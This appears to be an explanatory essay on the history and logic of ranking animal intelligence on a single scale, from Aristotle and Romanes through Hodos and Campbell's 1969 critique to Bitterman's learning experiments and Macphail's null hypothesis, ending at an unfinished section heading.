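# Whether Animal and Human Intelligence Lie on a Single Ladder

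## What would a single ladder of intelligence be?

People often arrange animal minds in one line, with insects near the bottom, then mice, cats and apes, and humans at the top. In this picture, intelligence works like height. Any two animals can be ranked by how much they have, and an animal's place in the line roughly indicates what it can do. The oldest name for this picture is *scala naturae*, Latin for "scale of nature", which refers to the idea that all living things form one series from lowest to highest. Psychologists who began comparing species in the nineteenth century adopted a version of it called the phylogenetic scale, which lines up living species as if each were a stage on the way to the next.

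Comparative psychologists, who study mind and behaviour across species, gave up the phylogenetic scale in the decades after 1969. Researchers still disagree about whether living species can be ranked by overall intelligence, and the question now also applies to descriptions of AI. Saying that an AI system has "mouse-level" or "cat-level" intelligence has a clear meaning only if mice and cats occupy levels of intelligence.

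### From Aristotle to Romanes

Historians usually trace the scale to Aristotle's *History of Animals*, written around 350 BC. Aristotle wrote that nature passes from lifeless things to animals so gradually that no one can fix the boundary. He placed plants just after lifeless things in "the upward scale", and sponges and some shellfish on the border between plants and animals. The animals above them differ by degrees in vitality and capacity for motion. Faculties also increase along the scale, since all living things reproduce, some can also sense, and the more intelligent animals have memory and live with their young for longer.

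His account of minds fits a ladder less well than his reputation suggests. He thought some human qualities differ from those of animals only in amount, but a man can have more of one quality than an animal and less of another. He thought other human qualities have only an analogue in animals. Where people have knowledge and wisdom, certain animals have "some other natural potentiality akin to these". If an animal's faculty merely corresponds to a human one, there may be no common amount to compare.

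In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin stressed gradation because he wanted to show that the human mind could have evolved from animal minds, which required a gap that evolution could cross. He granted that the gap was immense, but held that it "certainly is one of degree and not of kind" because love, memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in other animals, sometimes only in rudimentary form and sometimes well developed.

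That sentence became the motto of mental continuity. It doesn't imply a single scale, though readers easily think it does, because Darwin listed many faculties and each could vary by degree on its own. One species might have a better memory than another but less curiosity, and both differences would still be of degree. However, Darwin did write of an "ascending organic scale", and Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, observe that he rejected a linear scale less firmly for minds than for bodies. He discussed animal minds in terms of their similarity to the human mind.

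George Romanes, Darwin's friend and student, gave the scale numbered levels. In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he said he aimed to report the "grade of psychological development" of each animal group. A year later, his *Mental Evolution in Animals* included a diagram with fifty levels, from the bare excitability of living matter up to the mind of civilised man. Animals filled the first 28, and a parallel column placed human infants of various ages on the same levels. The upper part of the animal column ran as follows.

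| Level | Animals | Ability that marked the level for Romanes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Insect larvae, segmented worms | Simple instincts |
| 19 | Molluscs | Learning from individual experience |
| 20 | Insects and spiders | Recognising offspring |
| 21 | Fish and amphibians | Associating things by similarity |
| 22 | Crabs and other higher crustaceans | Reason, in its first form |
| 23 | Reptiles, octopuses and their relatives | Recognising individual people |
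| 24 | Ants, bees and wasps | Communicating ideas |
| 25 | Birds | Recognising pictures, understanding words, dreaming |
| 26 | Rodents, and carnivores other than dogs | Understanding mechanisms |
| 27 | Monkeys and elephants | Using tools |
| 28 | Apes and dogs | "Indefinite morality" |

Much of the evidence was anecdotal. Romanes credited some mammals with benevolence partly because a correspondent had watched a cat carry fish bones out to a starving stray. The logic of the chart is a bigger problem than the quality of the stories. Romanes admitted that an animal with a lower general rank sometimes has a particular faculty more highly developed than an animal above it. He thought dogs were "unquestionably superior" to cats in general intelligence, but that cats were better at working door latches, which he attributed to their paws. He bracketed levels 21 to 23 together because amphibians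 could recognise people and fish could possibly reason, abilities he had assigned to higher levels.

Romanes also explained that he had picked the abilities in the chart's right-hand column as "convenient indices to mark the general upward progress of mental evolution". If he chose them because they followed the order he already had in mind, the neat climb in the chart can't count as evidence that animals form a line.

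### Four claims in one picture

Romanes offered his diagram as both a probable history of how mind developed and a grading of living animals. People who describe intelligence as a ladder usually make two more claims as well. A person can accept any one of the four without accepting all the others, and different evidence bears on each.

The descent claim is that living species are stages of one evolutionary sequence, and their ancestry shows that it is false. No cat descended from a rat, and no human from a chimpanzee. Their lineages have been evolving separately for millions of years, so, as William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969, there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression. Psych Web's *Early Comparative Psychology*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes what such a progression from rat to cat to monkey to human would suggest, which is that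 a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, and a clever cat like a monkey. A phylogenetic tree shows descent accurately, as a branching chart with every living species at the tip of its own branch.

The ranking claim is that living species can be put in order of overall mental performance, whatever their ancestry. It could still be true even though the descent claim is false. Mice, cats, horses and elephants can be ordered by body weight, for example, although none of them is an earlier stage of another. Researchers test the ranking claim by giving several species the same tasks and checking whether the same animals consistently score higher. They also have to check that a poor score reflects the ability in question, since an animal may fail because it can't see the display or doesn't want the reward.

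Even if such a ranking exists, it might have no single cause. Decathlon officials rank athletes by adding up points from ten events, and the total is useful even if sprinting and throwing draw on different muscles and training. The stronger, common-cause claim is that species differ in overall performance because they differ in the amount of one underlying capacity, such as a general power of learning. Statistical evidence on this claim concerns whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, either among individuals of one species (a pattern that psychologists summarise with a factor named *g*) or across species (the corresponding factor is *G*). Anatomical evidence concerns whether brain size or the number of neurons predicts performance on many tasks at once.

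*Heliconius* butterflies show how the common-cause claim could fail. They feed on pollen and have to remember routes between distant plants. They have evolved greatly enlarged mushroom bodies, brain structures in which insects form memories, and they have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies. A rise in general capacity should also have made them better at learning smells, but Leadbeater and Thornton describe experiments in which they did no better than the comparison species at learning to associate odours. The likely explanation is that different parts of the mushroom bodies handle sights and smells, so growth in one need not help the other. One group of insects can't settle the matter for mammals or birds, but it does show that more brain tissue and better memory for one kind of thing can evolve without a general improvement.

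The last claim is nesting, which means that each rung contains all the abilities of the rungs below and adds something new. Aristotle's scheme, in which sensation is added to reproduction, has this form, and so does a chart that places tool use above the understanding of mechanisms. People rely on nesting when they reason that an ape must be able to do anything a rat can do, or that a machine that writes essays must have passed the level of a cat long ago. Testing the claim means comparing particular abilities one at a time, and one well-supported case of a lower-ranked species outperforming a higher-ranked one is enough to refute it as a universal rule. Psych Web gives the example of a bloodhound, which would rate far above a human on a test of recognising odours. A defender can reply that a sense of smell isn't intelligence. That may be right, but the defender then needs to explain which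 abilities do count, on some basis other than humans being good at them.

### Profiles and dominance

Capability profiles help with the ranking and nesting claims. An animal's capability profile lists its scores on separate abilities instead of combining them into one score. One profile dominates another if its scores are at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. In symbols, profile (a₁, …, aₙ) dominates (b₁, …, bₙ) if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for some i.

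Here are three invented animals, with invented scores out of ten.

| | Memory | Tool use | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Ape | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Third animal | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The bird and the ape both beat the third animal on all three abilities, so they dominate it, and it is fair to rank them above it on these tests. Neither the bird nor the ape dominates the other, because the bird has the better memory and the ape is better at the other two abilities.

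A ladder is what mathematicians call a total order, in which any two items can be ranked, as whole numbers can. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Dominance gives a partial order, and its diagram here looks like a fork, with the third animal at the bottom and the bird and the ape on separate prongs.

A strong form of nesting would remove the fork. If every animal did everything the animals below it did at least as well, and did something better, then the higher of any two would dominate the lower, and a total order would follow with no further assumptions. A weaker form, in which higher animals only have the abilities of lower ones to some extent, does not guarantee a total order, because the bird and the ape both have all three abilities and we still cannot tell from this which ranks higher.

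### Averages and weights

The usual way to force a total order is to average the scores. With equal weights, the ape scores (5 + 8 + 7)/3 = 6.67 and the bird (9 + 6 + 4)/3 = 6.33, so the ape ranks higher. If memory counts twice, the bird's average rises to (9 + 9 + 6 + 4)/4 = 7.0 and the ape's falls to (5 + 5 + 8 + 7)/4 = 6.25, so the bird ranks higher. The order flips once memory counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other abilities, so even a modest disagreement about its importance can change the ranking.

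The third animal comes last under both schemes, and would under any other that gave every ability some positive weight. In general, an animal that scores at least as high as another on every ability, and higher on at least one, ranks above it whatever positive weights are used. The order of two animals does depend on the weights if each is better than the other at something.

A researcher who combines test scores into a total has chosen weights, even without mentioning them. Including two memory tests in a set of four tasks has the same effect as counting memory twice. So does marking the memory test out of twenty and the others out of ten, then adding up the raw scores. "Equal weights" therefore aren't neutral, because they depend on how someone divided the mind into tests and what units they used. Dominance doesn't depend on units, since stretching a scale never changes who did better on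 it, but it does depend on the list of abilities. If the invented third animal had a bloodhound's nose and the table included odour recognition, no other animal would dominate it. Adding tests can break dominance between two animals that differ on the original tests, but it can't create dominance where each already beat the other on something.

Defenders of the scale have sometimes protected it by giving no weight to abilities that do not fit it. In 1833, the Oxford physician John Kidd considered the objection that bees and ants seem more intelligent than many animals higher in the scale. He answered that their feats were "referable to instinct, rather than intelligence". The distinction may be real, and a good test can separate a flexible solution from a fixed routine. But if defenders discount the bee's abilities only because it would otherwise rank too high, the scale cannot be refuted.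 Romanes, by contrast, ranked the same insects above reptiles.

Anyone with a table of scores can compute an average, so the existence of a ranking shows very little. It is harder to justify the weights by anything other than taste. The choice of weights might hardly matter if species came out in much the same order on different abilities, such as memory, tool use and self-control, because most reasonable weightings would then agree. A general theory of intelligence might supply weights from outside the tests by specifying which problems a mind has to solve and how much each one counts. A practical purpose can supply them too. Someone who needs an animal to find buried seeds months later has a good reason to put nearly all the weight on memory, and will rank the bird first. That ranking is real, but it applies to that job, and another job would need a different one.

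## Why did comparative psychologists reject the phylogenetic scale?

For much of the twentieth century, many comparative psychologists thought evolution had already ranked animals. They therefore saw no need to decide how much weight to give different abilities, and only checked whether test scores followed the ranking. In 1969 Hodos and Campbell objected that evolution provides no such ranking. Their article, *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*, became the standard case against the phylogenetic scale, and even critics who rejected the claim in its title conceded its main point.

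### The scale in the laboratory

Harry Harlow, who later ran a famous monkey laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, began his primate research at the Madison zoo in the early 1930s with a bare table and two tin cups. His team put food under one cup while an animal watched, waited, and then let it choose. Earlier work had suggested that this delayed-reaction test was an excellent measure of general intelligence. The team therefore expected animals higher on the "phyletic scale" to manage longer delays, as Harlow recalled in a memoir, *Introduction to Monkey Research*.

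The lemur, which the team took to be the lowest primate in the zoo, did manage only the shortest delays, but the primates above it did not perform in order of rank. Baboons solved the problems easily, while the two chimpanzees did no better than the best monkeys. Two capuchins did poorly, but short memory did not seem to be general among South American monkeys, since a spider monkey from the same continent later coped with very long delays, knocking over the correct cup with her tail. With only one or two animals per species, these results can neither establish a ranking nor refute one. Notably, the team kept the scale despite the mismatch, attributing the chimpanzees' scores to youthful distractibility and the capuchins' largely to temperament.

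In 1958 Harlow wrote that psychologists could arrange learning problems by difficulty, and that animals' capabilities "would correspond roughly to their positions on the phylogenetic scale". In 1965 M. E. Bitterman wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". His experiments on goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys became Hodos and Campbell's main example.

### The argument of 1969

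The psychologist Euan Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, quotes the core of Hodos and Campbell's reply. Their reasoning has four steps.

1. Evolution branches, so no living species is the ancestor of another.
2. To describe how intelligence evolved in an animal, a researcher has to describe the intelligence of that animal's successive ancestors.
3. The monkey's ancestors did not include a goldfish, a turtle, a pigeon or a rat.
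4. Differences in how these five animals learn therefore don't trace the evolution of intelligence, however carefully someone measures them.

Hodos and Campbell concluded that such comparisons "do not permit generalizations to be made about the evolution of intelligence". The dates below make the problem easier to see. They are rounded estimates from fossils and DNA, and could change by millions of years without affecting the argument.

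| Lineages that separated | Roughly when |
|---|---|
| Goldfish from the other four animals | 430 million years ago |
| Rat and monkey from turtle and pigeon | 320 million years ago |
| Turtle from pigeon | 260 million years ago |
| Rat from monkey | 90 million years ago |

The last common ancestor of the turtle and the monkey lived about 320 million years ago and was neither a turtle nor a monkey. Both lines have had the same amount of time to change since then. The pigeon is no more closely related to the monkey than the turtle is, because the pigeon and the turtle belong to the same branch. The order goldfish, monkey, rat, turtle, pigeon fits the evolutionary tree as well as the familiar order that ends with the monkey, so the familiar order does not come from the tree.

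An animal that has kept some ancestral traits can't be assumed to resemble its ancestor in every other way. *The great chain of being is still here* (Rigato and Minelli, 2013) explains that biologists can call a trait primitive or advanced, but every species is a mosaic of old and new traits. Humans, for instance, have kept the five-fingered hand of early land vertebrates, while horses have evolved a single hoof, so horses have changed more in this trait. Likewise, a turtle whose skeleton has changed little might have a newly evolved way of learning, and nobody could tell from the skeleton.

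Comparative psychologists already had doubts about their field when the article appeared. In 1950, Frank Beach had complained that the albino rat was displacing other species in the laboratory. Tolman (1989) writes that doubts grew until 1969, when Hodos and Campbell declared the field's evolutionary ambitions misplaced, and that Robert Lockard announced the "fall of comparative psychology" two years later.

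### What close relatives can show

Researchers can learn about ancestors from living animals, but they need the evolutionary tree to do so. Suppose that humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans can all solve some puzzle, while rhesus monkeys and capuchins cannot. The orangutan's line separated from the other great apes about 15 million years ago. The rhesus monkey's line split from the ape line about 28 million years ago, and the capuchin's a little over 40 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that the ability evolved once, on the line leading to the great apes, between 28 and 15 million years ago. If the common ancestor of all six already had it, the rhesus and capuchin lines must each have lost it separately. Testing gibbons, whose line branched off about 20 million years ago, would narrow the interval.

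Biologists call this kind of inference ancestral state reconstruction. Revell (2025), in *Ancestral State Reconstruction of Phenotypic Characters*, describes it as estimating the unknown traits of ancestors at a tree's branching points, and ranks it among the most popular analyses in its field. Researchers now usually calculate how probable each history is instead of just counting changes. The estimates are generally less certain for more remote ancestors.

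Close relatives also help show why an ability evolved, since they differ in fewer other ways. The *Heliconius* butterflies are one example. Leadbeater and Thornton describe another, in which researchers gave a set of cognitive tests to rhesus macaques, which have a despotic social life, and to the more tolerant Barbary macaques. If a particular social life drives the evolution of social intelligence, the two species might have differed, but the researchers found no difference in social cognition. Perhaps both species know what others can see, and rhesus macaques use that knowledge to beat rivals to food while Barbary macaques use it to coordinate friendly contact. Comparing two species provides only one test of the idea, so a convincing answer would need the same contrast in many separate lineages.

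Distantly related species can also be compared using an evolutionary tree, though the results are harder to interpret. In a commentary on Macphail, Bitterman discussed a learning effect found in mammals and, in a related form, in pigeons, but not in turtles, toads or goldfish. He suggested that the mechanism evolved in a common reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals. On the tree that biologists now accept, that animal was also an ancestor of turtles, so either turtles later lost the mechanism or birds and mammals evolved it separately. Each explanation requires two evolutionary changes, so the pattern alone can't show which is right.

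Distant species are also worth comparing for a reason unrelated to ancestry. Macphail agreed with Hodos and Campbell about evolution but thought they had missed the theory behind Bitterman's work. Bitterman wanted to test the widespread assumption that all animals learn in the same basic way, and a clear difference between any two species would refute it. Very different animals are a sensible place to look for such a difference. Finding one would also help explain how learning works. If two species form simple associations equally well but only one succeeds at a further task, that task probably requires more than simple association.

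### Grades instead of rungs

Some psychologists accepted the evolutionary tree but tried to keep the idea of higher and lower species. Matthew Yarczower and Linda Hazlett in 1977, and Gilbert Gottlieb in 1984, defended anagenesis, which Gottlieb defined as "the progressive evolution of adaptive behavior, learning ability or intelligence". Their position depends on distinguishing clades from grades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, while a grade is a level of organisation that separate lineages can reach independently, as birds and mammals did when each evolved warm blood. If intelligence comes in grades, a crow and a monkey could be in the same grade without sharing a recent ancestor.

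Gottlieb (1999) gave the example of ants that weave nests, in which Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson had identified three progressive grades of nest building across four genera that evolved the behaviour independently. Nest building suits grading because it is one activity with a recognisable direction of improvement. Intelligence covers many activities, so ranking it requires deciding what counts as improvement across all of them.

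Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, looked for that standard in behavioural flexibility and complexity. He built on T. C. Schneirla, who had ranked animals by how much their behaviour could change with experience, and on a five-level scheme that Schneirla had published with Ethel Tobach. That scheme put all primates on the top level. Greenberg thought primates varied too much for a single level, so he divided it into primates without language, apes that use language, and humans, making seven levels in all. He may have been right about primates, but he did not look for similar divisions among birds or fish, and a scale with more levels near humans will make humans look further ahead.

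Greenberg also cited a proposal by Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho to measure evolutionary progress by complexity, which they defined as the number of different types of component in an organism. They thought this gave "a practicable partial ordering of species". A partial ordering can leave some species unranked against each other, so even this defence of progress does not establish a ladder, which must rank them all. Having more types of component also does not show that an animal is more intelligent.

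Jack Hailman offered a more exact test, which Gottlieb endorsed. It uses two standard learning problems. In a reversal problem, the animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the other. In an oddity problem, it has to pick the object that differs from the rest. Hailman proposed that reversal is the higher ability if every animal that masters it can also learn oddity, but some animals learn oddity without mastering reversal.

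Hailman's test could in principle establish a ladder from data, without any appeal to descent. Suppose that in every pair of abilities on some list, one ability occurs only in animals that also have the other. The animals must then fall into a line, apart from ties. Otherwise, two animals would each have an ability the other lacked, say a pigeon with X but not Y and a fish with Y but not X, which contradicts the assumption. A single well-tested pair of species like this would therefore be enough for the test to fail. Gottlieb acknowledged that psychologists had no generally agreed hierarchy of abilities, and he called anagenesis "a nonuniform trend" that need not appear in every major animal group.

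Campbell and Hodos replied to the defenders of anagenesis in 1991, in *The Scala Naturae Revisited*. According to Greenberg, they objected that evolutionary scientists couldn't agree on what anagenesis meant, and he conceded the disagreement. Some writers applied the word to changes within a clade and others to changes between grades, and some suspected that it merely reflected a human-centred view of nature. Greenberg answered that current usage had settled on "progressive evolutionary change". But that definition leaves open what counts as progress, which was the difficulty Hodos and Campbell had raised. Campbell and Hodos also cited Jack Demarest's complaint that learning leaves no fossils, so nobody can discover the course of its evolution. This objection is weaker, since researchers can infer the traits of ancestors from living relatives, although they need an evolutionary tree to do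 so and can't rely on a list of grades.

Greenberg also made a practical argument, quoting Tobach's point that comparisons can be useful even between species that aren't closely related. For example, testing thalidomide on sea urchin eggs might have revealed its dangers. That is a good reason to study distant species, but Hodos and Campbell objected mainly to conclusions about evolution, and a useful toxicity test doesn't support any such conclusions.

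Macphail worked out the conditions under which grades would reveal evolutionary history. Suppose that intelligence consists of devices A, B and C, and that every lineage acquires them in that order because B can evolve only in an animal that already has A, and C only in one that already has B. A living species with A and B would then show roughly what the ancestors of a species with all three were like, even if the two species were only distantly related. It would also make sense to call the species with all three more advanced.

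The inference fails if lineages can take different routes. One lineage might go from A to B to C, and another from A to D. Macphail thought it reasonable to call the ABC species more intelligent if it solved more problems than the AD species. But no ancestor of the ABC species ever had D, so the AD species does not represent a stage those ancestors went through. Gottlieb's nonuniform trend does not meet Macphail's condition, because it allows lineages to differ. Macphail also doubted that experiments had shown any differences in intelligence among nonhuman vertebrates. Without such differences, these species could not be sorted into grades of intelligence.

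### What the tree argument leaves open

Hodos and Campbell refuted the descent claim, and defenders of anagenesis accepted the refutation. Gottlieb wrote that nobody could dispute the "factual basis" of what Hodos and Campbell had said about lineages.

An evolutionary tree doesn't refute the claim that species can be ranked by intelligence, because it contains no information about how well they perform. Derek Bickerton, a linguist who also commented on Macphail, defended such a ranking, writing that "there really is a *scala naturae*". He based it on the variety and flexibility of what animals do. For example, he said that people can teach dogs, but not frogs, to retrieve sticks, though he admitted he hadn't tried it with frogs. He also conceded that calling this mixture of qualities "intelligence" would only give a name to a miscellaneous collection, which again raises the problem of how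 to weight the different qualities.

The common-cause claim survives too, since one underlying capacity could vary among species on a branching tree. Lockard attacked this claim in 1971, writing that what psychologists had called intelligence was an "aggregate of special abilities", each evolved in response to a particular ecological problem. His attack needs different evidence from Hodos and Campbell's, though people often group the two. As Macphail observed, two species can live in different environments and still solve some problems by the same means.

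Nesting also remains possible, but the most natural reason to expect it is gone. Rats and goldfish both inherited whatever abilities their common ancestor had 430 million years ago, and each line has since been free to add some and lose others. If rats had descended from goldfish instead, there would be some reason to expect them to have kept the goldfish's abilities and added to them.

### Ladder language after the ladder

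Biologists still write about "lower" and "higher" organisms. Rigato and Minelli searched 67,413 biology articles published in 16 leading journals between 2005 and 2010 and found phrases such as "lower vertebrates" and "higher plants" in 1,287 of them, or 1.91 percent. The rate was highest, at 6.14 percent, in *Molecular Biology and Evolution*, whose authors might be expected to avoid such phrases, though they also compare distant groups more often than most biologists do. Some authors may use "higher plants" as a customary name without believing in a ladder, and the search would miss authors who ranked species in other words.

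Leadbeater and Thornton, introducing a 2025 journal issue on the evolution of animal minds, write that remnants of the linear scale have "lingered" in comparative psychology, perhaps because the field grew out of a psychology centred on the human mind. They object in particular to treating associative learning, in which an animal links one event with another, as the bottom rung of an evolutionary ladder. Evolution can change which events an animal notices, how readily it links them and how long the links last, so much of the variety among animal minds may come from changes to these supposedly simple processes. Leadbeater and Thornton think the field is now moving away from searching for a hierarchy of basic and complex abilities.

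*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025), in the same issue, is less optimistic. It points out that researchers routinely call mental abilities "higher", "advanced" or "sophisticated", although hardly anyone writes about higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. It also discusses the description of crows as "feathered apes". The phrase still treats the ape as the standard, even though it seems to reject the ladder by putting a bird beside our closest relatives. Nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows, although that question should be just as natural if crows and apes have evolved similar minds.

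Barton and Barrett trace this to the abilities that researchers choose to study. Reasoning, planning and executive control entered comparative psychology from theories of the human mind, so ranking species by these abilities is likely to put humans at the top. Other species will then appear to differ in how much of the human mind they have. There is little reason to expect the traits that make humans unusual to be the ones that distinguish a crow from an octopus. Leadbeater and Thornton allow that a focus on human traits makes sense for studying how the human mind evolved. Barton and Barrett disagree even there, because researchers can't tell what is unique about humans until they know how minds vary in general.

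Their deeper objection is that mental abilities can't be separated from the senses and bodies that animals use to exercise them. They cite a classic test in which an infant repeatedly finds a toy at place A, then watches an adult hide it at place B, but still reaches for A. Psychologists have often used this test to measure whether infants understand that hidden objects continue to exist. Yet experimenters could get infants to succeed by attaching weights to their arms at a certain point, or by standing them up. Since a change of posture can alter the result, the test can't be measuring a concept alone. The same problem affects comparisons between an animal with hands and one with a beak, and Barton and Barrett extend the objection to rankings by brain size.

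This would undermine the ranking claim as well as the descent claim, but it is contested. In the same journal issue, Zegni Triki and colleagues propose that fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition and differ mainly in their sensory and motor equipment. Their proposal assumes that researchers can distinguish cognition from that equipment, and the infant experiment shows only that one test failed to do so.

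Barton and Barrett don't deny that distantly related animals can evolve similar abilities independently, but they ask researchers to show this using the evolutionary tree. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived about 320 million years ago, and a researcher who calls a shared ability convergent needs evidence that this ancestor lacked it. That means testing many other birds, reptiles and mammals, including species that nobody expects to do well. The researcher must then find out whether crows and apes solve the problem in the same way, because two animals can get the same score by different means.

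## Do species learn in different ways?

Laboratory work on animal learning began with a result that fits poorly with the idea of a single ladder. Around 1900, Edward Thorndike gave similar problems to fish, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. Monkeys seemed to learn more than cats, and faster, but the course of learning looked much the same in every species. Thorndike suggested that the underlying process might also be the same, in people as well as animals. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) describes how this view became dominant. Ivan Pavlov reached it independently while working with dogs, and psychologists who expected to find the same laws of learning in every species saw little reason to study more than a few convenient ones.

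To test the assumption, Bitterman asked, as Macphail explains, whether the same changes in conditions affected different animals in the same way. If they did not, the animals might be learning by different means, not just at different speeds. He did not rely only on the number of trials each species needed, since a goldfish may be slower than a rat for many reasons.

### Reversals and odds

Two kinds of problem seemed to reveal such a difference. One, serial reversal learning, repeats the reversal problem from Hailman's test many times. Suppose an animal has learned to choose a red panel over a green one for food. When the experimenter switches the food to green without any signal, the animal keeps choosing red for a while, then gradually changes over. The experimenter then moves the food back to red, and continues switching it, counting the errors in each reversal. An animal that only loses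 one habit and builds up another may find the tenth reversal about as hard as the second, whereas one that gets better at reversing makes fewer errors each time. Ideally it makes just one, because the first unrewarded choice shows that the food has moved.

In probability learning, neither choice is always right. Suppose that red yields food on a random 70 percent of trials and green on the other 30 percent. An animal that always picks red, which psychologists call "maximising", gets food 70 percent of the time, the best it can do. An animal that picks red on a random 70 percent of trials and green on the rest, which they call "matching", gets food only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. People often match in tasks like this, so maximising isn't in itself a sign of higher intelligence.

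Rats improved over successive reversals and tended to maximise, while goldfish did not improve and matched. Bitterman called these types of behaviour "ratlike" and "fishlike", and tested other animals to see which they showed. He used visual versions of the tasks, in which the food went with a colour or pattern, and spatial versions, in which it went with the left or right side.

| | Spatial reversal | Spatial probability | Visual reversal | Visual probability |
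|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Rat | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike |
| Pigeon | Ratlike | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike |
| Turtle | Ratlike | Ratlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |
| Goldfish | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike | Fishlike |

These results fit a ladder and would pass Hailman's test for a hierarchy, because pigeons were ratlike on every problem where turtles were, and rats and monkeys were ratlike on every problem where pigeons were. Bitterman concluded that new ways of learning appear in spatial problems before visual ones as one goes up the scale, but that evolutionary reading is incompatible with a branching tree. Even as a plain ranking, the table was weak. It rested on four problems, it put rats level with monkeys, and turtles performed like rats when the food went with a side but like fish when it went with a colour. In later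 experiments goldfish, the bottom row of the table, did improve across reversals under some conditions, and Bitterman retracted the claim that they never do.

### Failures that look intellectual

Bitterman himself had named the main danger in such comparisons, the contextual variable, which is anything other than intellect that can make an animal fail. Examples are weak hunger, poor eyesight, an unappealing reward or an apparatus that suits hands better than beaks. Experimenters can't simply make two species equally hungry, because nobody can say when a goldfish is as hungry as a rat.

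His remedy was systematic variation. If fish fail a problem with a food reward, the experimenter tests them again at several levels of food deprivation. If they fail at every level while rats succeed across a wide range, hunger is an unlikely explanation. The experimenter then varies the type of reward, the cues and the apparatus in the same way. This takes a lot of time, and Macphail noted that researchers had rarely done it.

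How well a species does on a test can depend on the details of the experiment, as studies of pigeons in mazes show. A radial maze has several arms leading out from a centre, with food at the end of each, so an efficient animal remembers where it has been and visits each arm only once. Rats are very good at this. In 1981 Bond and colleagues reported that pigeons did much worse, and attributed this to a poor memory for places. Four years later Roberts and Van Veldhuizen changed the training and the maze, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study.

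A second dispute, over how animals react to a cut in their reward, was never settled as clearly. Rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed sharply when the reward fell to 16, and ended up slower than rats that had only ever received 16. When Bitterman and a colleague cut some goldfish's reward from 40 worms to four, the fish didn't slow down. Bitterman first proposed that rats learn to expect a particular reward, while fish only link a stimulus to a response. He gave up that explanation after finding that goldfish also link one stimulus to another, such as a background colour to the line displayed on it, but the difference in behaviour remained.

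Macphail pointed out that rats don't always show the effect either. It disappears in a runway when the reward changes from strong to weak sugar solution, and young rats show it clearly with milk but only marginally with pellets. Perhaps experimenters had not found the right reward or measurement for goldfish. Bitterman replied that they had already tried fish pellets, live worms and liquid foods, and had measured swimming, target striking and feeding. Two studies did report the effect in goldfish, but he considered them badly flawed, and Macphail admitted that they were far from satisfactory. They disagreed partly because there is no rule for how many failures are enough to conclude that a species lacks the effect.

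### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1982, Macphail surveyed the research on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had yet traced a difference in performance between two nonhuman species to a difference in intellect. In a 1987 article, he therefore proposed a null hypothesis, meaning a default assumption that there is no difference in intellect, which stands until evidence overturns it. He drew four conclusions from this hypothesis.

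1. Nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intellect, either in kind or in amount.
2. Their ways of learning are general, and did not evolve to suit particular habitats.
3. Their intelligent behaviour depends mainly on forming associations, which lets them detect what causes what.
4. Humans stand apart because they have a specialised capacity for acquiring language, which involves more than association.

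Macphail used "intellect" to mean a general ability to solve problems using past experience. He claimed that any two vertebrates are equally good at connecting events that they detect equally well. He expected this because causes produce effects in every habitat, and an animal that can spot the connection has an advantage in all of them. He accepted that a monkey learns things that a frog never will. A monkey sees more detail and can handle objects, so it has more events to associate.

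Macphail also held that one species' success shows nothing about another species that nobody has tested. Chimpanzees learned to stand on a box to reach a banana, which many people took as a sign of insight. Epstein and colleagues later got pigeons to solve a version of the same problem. Critics objected that the pigeons' task differed from the original. Macphail considered this irrelevant, because only pigeons' failure on a suitable version could show that they lacked something chimpanzees had.

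Macphail's hypothesis describes a plateau, with goldfish, pigeons and chimpanzees at the same level and only humans above them. He expected the gaps between these animals to close as experimenters dealt with contextual variables. If species formed a ladder, monkeys would stay ahead of rats, and rats ahead of fish, however well experimenters adapted the tests. If each species were a specialist, each would do best on problems from its own way of life, and their capability profiles would cross.

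### Should "no difference" be the default?

In responses published alongside the article, several researchers asked why the burden of proof should fall on people who believe in differences. James Kalat wrote that an equally natural null hypothesis is that frogs and lizards can't do a complex task until somebody shows that they can. He gave the example of delayed matching, in which an animal has to pick out something it saw earlier. His default conflicts with the article's, under which we would presume that a frog has the same abilities as a monkey.

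Kalat also noticed that Macphail changed his default assumption for language, presuming that animals differ from humans until someone proves otherwise. Macphail's reason was that researchers had set up programmes to find out whether apes and dolphins could acquire language, so "they cannot" should stand until one succeeds. But by the same reasoning, "frogs cannot do delayed matching" would stand until a frog does it.

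Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss warned that when a species fails a task, experimenters who expect no difference keep changing the task until it succeeds. The changes may let the animal get around the ability it lacks. They wanted researchers to scrutinize claims of similarity as closely as claims of difference. Macphail conceded in the article that there was "far too little evidence" to adopt his hypothesis with confidence.

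Macphail also thought he had positive evidence for a shared mechanism. The same long list of learning effects appears in animals with very different ancestors and habitats, which would be an odd coincidence if each species had its own learning devices. Andreas Elepfandt answered that if cause and effect work the same way everywhere, natural selection could have produced the same rules of learning several times through different machinery, just as it gave dolphins and fish similar fins. The shared effects are therefore better evidence that species perform similarly than that they share a single mechanism.

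### Could any experiment refute it?

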